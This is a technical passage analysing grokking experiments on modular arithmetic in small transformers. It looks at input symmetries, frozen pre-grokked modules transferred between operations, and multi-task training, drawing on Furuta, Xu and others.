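Although both have the sum form, 2a + b needs half the table and a + b needs at most 30%, probably because the transformer uses the same embedding for both inputs. Relabelling both inputs in the same way does not make a problem harder, which is why ab + a + b is as easy as ab. In 2a + b and ab + b, however, only a is relabelled. If each input had its own embedding, 2a + b and a + b would be the same problem, because the embedding vectors start out random.

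The extra difficulty may come from the transformer's shared embedding, judging by the weights that Doshi and colleagues wrote down for sums with coefficients. For 2a + b, a neuron that uses frequency k for b has to use frequency 2k for a. Their network has separate weights for the two inputs, so this is no harder than a + b. In a transformer that uses one embedding for both inputs, the embedding has to supply both frequencies, and the later layers have to use the right one for each input.

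Relabelling only one input also breaks the symmetry between the two inputs. *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* points out that in a commutative algebra, a network that predicts one ordering correctly also predicts the swapped one. A random 30% of the addition table therefore determines about 51% of it (1 − 0.7²), close to the 40% or 50% needed to learn the linear expressions. Power and colleagues had noticed that symmetric operations tend to require less data, and suspected this was partly because a transformer can easily ignore the order of its inputs.

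Other kinds of repetition besides symmetry between the inputs could also help. a² + b lacks that symmetry, but networks still grok it at r = 0.3, perhaps because a and −a give the same answers, so each example also gives the answer for a second pair of inputs. That doesn't explain why a² − b needs r = 0.4, and nothing discussed here explains why (a − b)⁴ needs r = 0.7.

### Partial learning of a² + ab + b²

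The test accuracies for a² + ab + b² suggest that the network learned something even when it failed to grok:

| Train fraction r | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + ab + b² | 34% | 47% | 56% | 65% | 74% | groks | groks |
| a² + ab + b² + a | 4.8% | 8.2% | 10% | 13% | 17% | 42% | 67% |

Up to r = 0.7, the accuracy in the first row is only 4 to 7 points above r. A network would score about r if it had memorized its training pairs and learned only that order does not matter, because the mirror image of a test pair has probability r of being in the training set. Furuta and colleagues do not draw this inference.

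The second row supports this. Adding a to a² + ab + b² hardly changes the problem, because it only shifts the polynomial's inputs and answers. The new polynomial still has a mirror symmetry, but (a, b) now has the same answer as (b − 1, a + 1) rather than (b, a). For example, (2, 5) and (4, 3) both give 41. With the symmetry shifted in this way, accuracy at r = 0.3 falls from 34% to 4.8%.

Park and colleagues' results for a² + ab + b² fit the same explanation, although their accuracies appear to cover the whole table, including the training pairs. (When they trained on 3,000 pairs of a + b together with their mirror images, accuracy was 53%, which is the share of the whole table that those pairs fill.) Knowing only the training pairs and their mirror images would then give the following scores:

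| Training pairs, out of 9,409 | Expected from mirror images alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| 8,000 | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| 9,000 | 99.8% | grokked (above 99%) |

Even the success with 9,000 pairs therefore does not require the network to have learned anything else about the polynomial.

With 80% of pairs in the training set (r = 0.8), the mirror symmetry alone would give Furuta and colleagues' network only 80% accuracy on unseen pairs, so it must have learned more. It may also have learned that changing the sign of both inputs leaves the answer unchanged. Each test pair then has three partners with the same answer, and the chance that at least one is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. Gromov's network, trained on 73% of the table, scored about 97%, close to the 98% that the two symmetries would give. He also judged from its high test loss that it had not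 learned all the right features. Sorting a network's mistakes by whether any partner was in the training set would show whether it had learned more than these symmetries.

This distinction matters for Hwang and Park's (2026) argument, in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, that networks generalize when they acquire the symmetries of a task. For addition, these are commutativity and associativity. All six of their modular operations have a sum form. The polynomial a² + ab + b² is commutative but not associative, and up to r = 0.7 commutativity seems to have let the network generalize no further than its training pairs with a and b swapped.

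At r = 0.9, Furuta and colleagues found that networks grok a³ + ab modulo 97 but not modulo 59 or 113. A different symmetry may explain this. Both 35³ and 35 × 61 equal 1 modulo 97, so replacing a by 35a and b by 61b leaves a³ + ab unchanged. Repeating the replacement gives a third pair with the same answer. The only number whose cube is 1 modulo 59 or 113 is 1 itself, so this symmetry doesn't exist there. The amount of data doesn't explain the result, since the table for 59 is smaller than the one for 97 and the table for 113 is larger.

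When the network trains on 90% of the table, both partners of a test pair are missing from the training data only 1% of the time, so a network that used only this symmetry would score about 99%. With 80% of the table (r = 0.8), it would score 96%. The measured accuracy there was 16%, so the network had not found the symmetry by then. Training on a³ + ab modulo 61, 103 or 109, where such triples also exist, would test the explanation.

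## Reusing trained parts and training on several operations at once

If multiplication is addition under new labels, some parts of a network that multiplies should also work in a network that adds. Furuta and colleagues tested this with what they call pre-grokked modules. They took part of a network that had grokked one operation, froze it, and built it into a new network that they trained on another operation. There were two versions of the test:

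- **Frozen embedding.** Everything except the embedding trains. If the new network groks sooner, they infer that the two operations share a representation of the numbers.
- **Frozen body.** The attention heads and hidden layer (called the body here) stay fixed. Only the embedding and the unembedding train, the latter being the final matrix that turns the network's last vector into scores. Faster grokking then suggests a shared algorithm.

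They took failure as a hint that the representations or algorithms differ.

### Transfer between the elementary operations

An embedding trained on addition speeds up grokking of subtraction, and vice versa, but embeddings don't transfer usefully between multiplication and either of these operations. With little training data, a body trained on addition speeds up grokking of multiplication, and vice versa, while a body trained on subtraction doesn't transfer to any elementary operation. Networks also fail to learn subtraction with a body trained on addition or multiplication.

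Furuta and colleagues found the exchange between addition and multiplication surprising. Discrete logarithms, which the paper does not use, would explain it. The body adds angles, and the rule for adding angles is the same whether a full turn has 97 steps or 96. A new embedding can therefore place each nonzero number at the angle of its logarithm, and the old body will add the logarithms. The embeddings can't be exchanged this way because one holds waves of the number and the other holds waves of its logarithm.

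Networks grok all three elementary operations even when the embedding is frozen at random values. In the first test, grokking with a reused embedding is therefore evidence of a shared representation only if the network groks faster or with less data.

A random embedding probably works where a trained one fails because training removes information, though Furuta and colleagues do not give this explanation. The 97 random vectors have 128 dimensions, so they are almost certainly linearly independent, and the next layer can build any wave from them. In a trained embedding, weight decay shrinks every direction that the task does not use. At their settings, it shrinks these directions by 0.1% per step, or by a factor of more than 20,000 over 10,000 steps. An embedding trained on multiplication therefore retains mostly a few waves of the logarithm, which cannot be linearly combined into the waves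 that addition needs.

### Transfer to polynomials

Furuta and colleagues then tried the frozen parts on 16 other operations. The table gives the smallest train fraction at which each network grokked. A dash means the network did not grok at any train fraction up to 0.9. The signs +, × and − mark parts from addition, multiplication and subtraction.

| Operation | From scratch | + embedding | × embedding | − embedding | + body | × body | − body |
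|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2a − b | 0.4 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2a + 3b | 0.4 | 0.3 | – | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| 2a − 3b | 0.4 | 0.3 | – | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| ab + b | 0.5 | – | 0.4 | – | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ab − b | 0.5 | – | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| (a + b)² | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| (a − b)² | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | – | – | 0.8 |
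| (a + b)² + a + b | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| a² − b² | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| a² − b | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| a² + ab + b² | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | – | – | – |
| (a + b)³ | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| (a − b)³ | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| a³ + ab | 0.9 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| a³ + ab² + b | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

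The gains are clearest in the first six rows, 2a ± b, 2a ± 3b and ab ± b. Addition's embedding lets 2a ± b and 2a ± 3b grok at r = 0.3. Multiplication's body lets all six operations grok at the same r, and addition's body lets five of them, as one would expect if both bodies simply add angles.

It is harder to see why addition's embedding helps with 2a + b, because a neuron that uses frequency k for b needs frequency 2k for a, and an embedding with a handful of key frequencies will rarely contain many such pairs. Later layers could double an angle using cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, but Furuta and colleagues did not check whether they do. They also did not try a frozen random embedding on these expressions, which would show how much of the gain comes from freezing alone.

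For the ten higher-degree polynomials, they conclude that pre-grokked models do not speed up grokking and can prevent it. That is mostly right. Of the 60 combinations, 38 need more data than training from scratch or fail altogether, and 18 make no difference. But four need less:

- a² − b with addition's body (0.3 instead of 0.4)
- a² − b with multiplication's body (also 0.3 instead of 0.4)
- (a − b)³ with addition's embedding (0.4 instead of 0.5)
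- a² + ab + b² with multiplication's embedding (0.7 instead of 0.8)

The count also understates any help, because five of the ten already grok from scratch at 0.3, the lowest fraction in the table. The two results for a² − b are consistent with a body that adds angles, because the new embedding can supply the waves of a² and b.

Apart from ab ± b, the embedding from multiplication works only for (a + b)², (a − b)², a² − b² and a² + ab + b². These four are exactly the operations in the table whose answer stays the same when both inputs change sign, a pattern that Furuta and colleagues do not mention. The cosine bias may be the reason, since an embedding with stronger cosines gives a and −a similar vectors, which makes operations harder to learn when the sign matters.

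### What a failed transfer can show

The frozen body from subtraction fails even on subtraction, because training didn't find again the embedding and unembedding that originally worked with it. So its failure on addition or multiplication can't show that those operations use different algorithms from subtraction.

Failures in the other direction are also hard to interpret. The body trained on addition can't learn a − b, but it learns 2a − b and 2a − 3b from 30% of the table (r = 0.3), so neither a minus sign nor sensitivity to order is enough to make it fail. The body trained on subtraction is useless for subtraction itself, but it lets the model grok (a + b)² + a + b at r = 0.3.

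Earlier work had already given reason to distrust frozen weights. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied a two-layer transformer that learns to copy labels from earlier in its input. They froze a fully trained first layer and trained a new second layer on top of it. The new layer learned much faster when the frozen layer came from a network with the same random starting values as the new network than when it came from either of two other networks, although all three frozen layers performed their function. This is an identifiability problem, because two networks can compute the same thing but store it along different directions, and a new layer then has to learn which directions to use. Singh and colleagues concluded that fixing weights is a poor way to isolate part of a computation, and fixed activations instead.

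Furuta and colleagues reply that they used the same random seed for the original network and the new one, and that the pairs that fail to help each other have quite different Fourier patterns, which a rotation of the weights could not produce. They also show that the spread across three seeds is small compared with the differences between conditions.

The first reply is a sensible precaution, but the subtraction body also had the same seed and still failed on its own task. The second reply is correct, since rotating a vector does not change its length and the Fourier patterns consist of lengths. It supports the claim that the embeddings for addition and multiplication differ, but it is weak evidence about algorithms, because those two operations have interchangeable bodies despite their very different Fourier patterns.

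A successful transfer is better evidence, but one more control would make it stronger. Furuta and colleagues report results for a random frozen embedding but not for a random frozen body, so it is unclear how much of the success depends on the body having grokked.

### Later experiments on transfer

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, also reuse embeddings, but within a single task. Their method, GrokTransfer, trains a small network until it generalizes at least partly, then uses its embedding to initialize a larger network, where the embedding continues to train. For modular addition, an eight-layer transformer needed 74 seconds of computation with this method, including 3 seconds for the small network, compared with 393 seconds when trained from scratch.

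Xu and colleagues describe the earlier work as initializing a model with parts from another task, but Furuta and colleagues froze those parts. This matters because training can correct a poor initial embedding only if it isn't frozen. GrokTransfer shows that an embedding with the right information can nearly remove the delay before generalization, but it doesn't test whether different operations need the same information. One of its preliminary experiments is closer to that question. Embedding numbers as their binary digits made learning smoother for addition but not for multiplication.

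Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested transfer from addition to subtraction directly in an appendix to *Two Speeds of Learning*. They froze all but the last linear layer of a network trained on addition modulo 113, and fitted a new linear layer to predict a − b. Networks that had grokked gave better test accuracy late in training than networks whose training recipe had been changed to remove the delay. This test is stricter than either of Furuta and colleagues' tests because it trains only the last layer.

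It is also easier in one respect. Chou and colleagues used only pairs in which a is larger than b, so the readout never has to distinguish a − b from b − a, which seems to be the difficult part of subtraction for the one-layer transformers. Chou and colleagues call the result preliminary and leave its mechanism to future work.

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transfer outside arithmetic. Their transformer, which reuses the same weights at successive layers, answers two-step questions such as when Barack's wife was born, for which it must first find the intermediate answer, Michelle. After the network had grokked such questions, they trained it further on 2,000 new facts without freezing any weights. The network could often complete the second step immediately when a new fact was needed in the first, but it failed when the new fact was needed in the second,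 even though it had found the right intermediate answer.

In another run, test accuracy rose after the usual delay, but the network did not find the intermediate answer on the way. It memorized the new facts and could not combine them with old ones. He and colleagues conclude that delayed generalization and the formation of a particular reasoning path can occur independently. This is a reason not to assume that every network with perfect test accuracy in the arithmetic experiments contains a reusable part. The comparison is loose, however, because the networks He and colleagues trained had to learn new facts under an old rule, whereas Furuta and colleagues kept the numbers and changed the rule.

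### Training on mixtures of operations

To test whether mixtures make grokking easier, Furuta and colleagues trained a single network on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, with the symbol between a and b indicating which one to perform. The network can grok all three at about the same time, which they call co-grokking. But r = 0.3, which is enough for each operation alone, is too little for the mixture, possibly because a single embedding has to hold both waves of each number and waves of its logarithm.

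Mixtures are more useful for a hard polynomial such as a² + ab + b², where also training on a² + b² and (a + b)² helps the network generalize. Mixtures of cubic polynomials also raise test accuracy, but it levels off below 100%.

The quadratic case has a simple possible explanation, which Furuta and colleagues do not give. As noted earlier, the hard polynomial is half the sum of the two easy ones:

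(a + b)² + (a² + b²) = 2(a² + ab + b²).

For a = 3 and b = 5, the easy polynomials (a + b)² and a² + b² equal 64 and 34, which add up to 98, or 1 modulo 97. Half of 1 modulo 97 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, and a² + ab + b² is also 9 + 15 + 25 = 49. A network that already computes both easy polynomials could therefore obtain the third by adding them and halving the sum, though a one-layer transformer may not have room for these extra steps.

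The easy polynomials might instead help by teaching the network the two symmetries described earlier (swapping a and b, and changing the sign of both), which all three polynomials share. At r = 0.3, those symmetries alone would give the network about 66% accuracy on a² + ab + b² (1 − 0.7³), compared with 34% when it trains only on that polynomial. Accuracy well above 66% would mean the network had learned something more, possibly the half-sum.

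In later multi-task experiments, Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, used a different design, training two-layer transformers on half the table with a shared trunk and a separate output layer for each operation. There is no operation symbol, so the network computes the answer for every operation on each pair of inputs. With any weight decay above zero, the networks grokked both addition and multiplication, and also all three operations when Xu included a² + b². Because Xu always trained on half the table, these runs don't test whether a mixture needs more data than a single operation.

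Xu reports that multiplication groks first, then a² + b², then addition. Multiplication does mostly come before addition. With three operations, it grokked earlier than addition in 12 of 15 runs, tied in two and grokked later in one. Only six runs show the full order without ties. With two operations, multiplication usually leads by 67 to 200 steps out of more than 13,000, but at the weakest weight decay addition groks 866 steps earlier on average. Xu attributes the order to a² + b² sharing multiplicative structure with ab, whereas addition is algebraically distinct. But all three operations can be treated as addition, since multiplying is adding logarithms and a² + b² is adding squares, so the small gaps are less surprising than the order.

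Sharing also seems to slow learning. At a weight decay of 1.0, networks trained on three operations took 12,300 to 30,500 steps to reach 90% test accuracy on each. In Xu (2026), *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, similar networks trained on only one operation (addition, subtraction, multiplication or a² + b²) passed 95% within 5,000 steps.

That paper also looked for reuse between operations. Xu found the directions in which the attention weights were changing most, shifted the weights slightly along them and recorded which inputs were affected. For addition, the effect was concentrated around frequency 26. For a² + b² trained alone, the strongest frequency was 17, and frequency 26 had 9% of the power. When a² + b² shared a trunk with addition and multiplication, frequency 26 became the strongest, with 20% of the power.

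Xu interprets this shift as the model reusing what it learned for addition to compute a² + b², in line with the identity a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab. The shift gives some support to this, but 80% of the power is at other frequencies, and features that combine addition with multiplication explain only 16% of the variance in the effect for a² + b². The operation also has a sum form already and groks easily when trained alone, so the model doesn't need addition to learn it. As a next step, Xu suggests training a² + b² with only addition, and then with only multiplication, to find out which of them causes the shift.

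In another paper, *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (dated 2025, though it cites work from 2026), Xu tested whether the operations stay separate inside the shared trunk. Xu used addition's gradients to identify the ten directions that mattered most to it, then deleted them from the trained weights. Accuracy on addition fell by 10 to 35 percentage points, while accuracy on multiplication and a² + b² changed by at most one point. Yet every weight matrix contributed to all three operations, and no way of splitting up the final matrices isolated any one of them. Freezing and moving whole matrices from such a network, as Furuta and colleagues did with single-task networks, would therefore transfer parts of all three operations.
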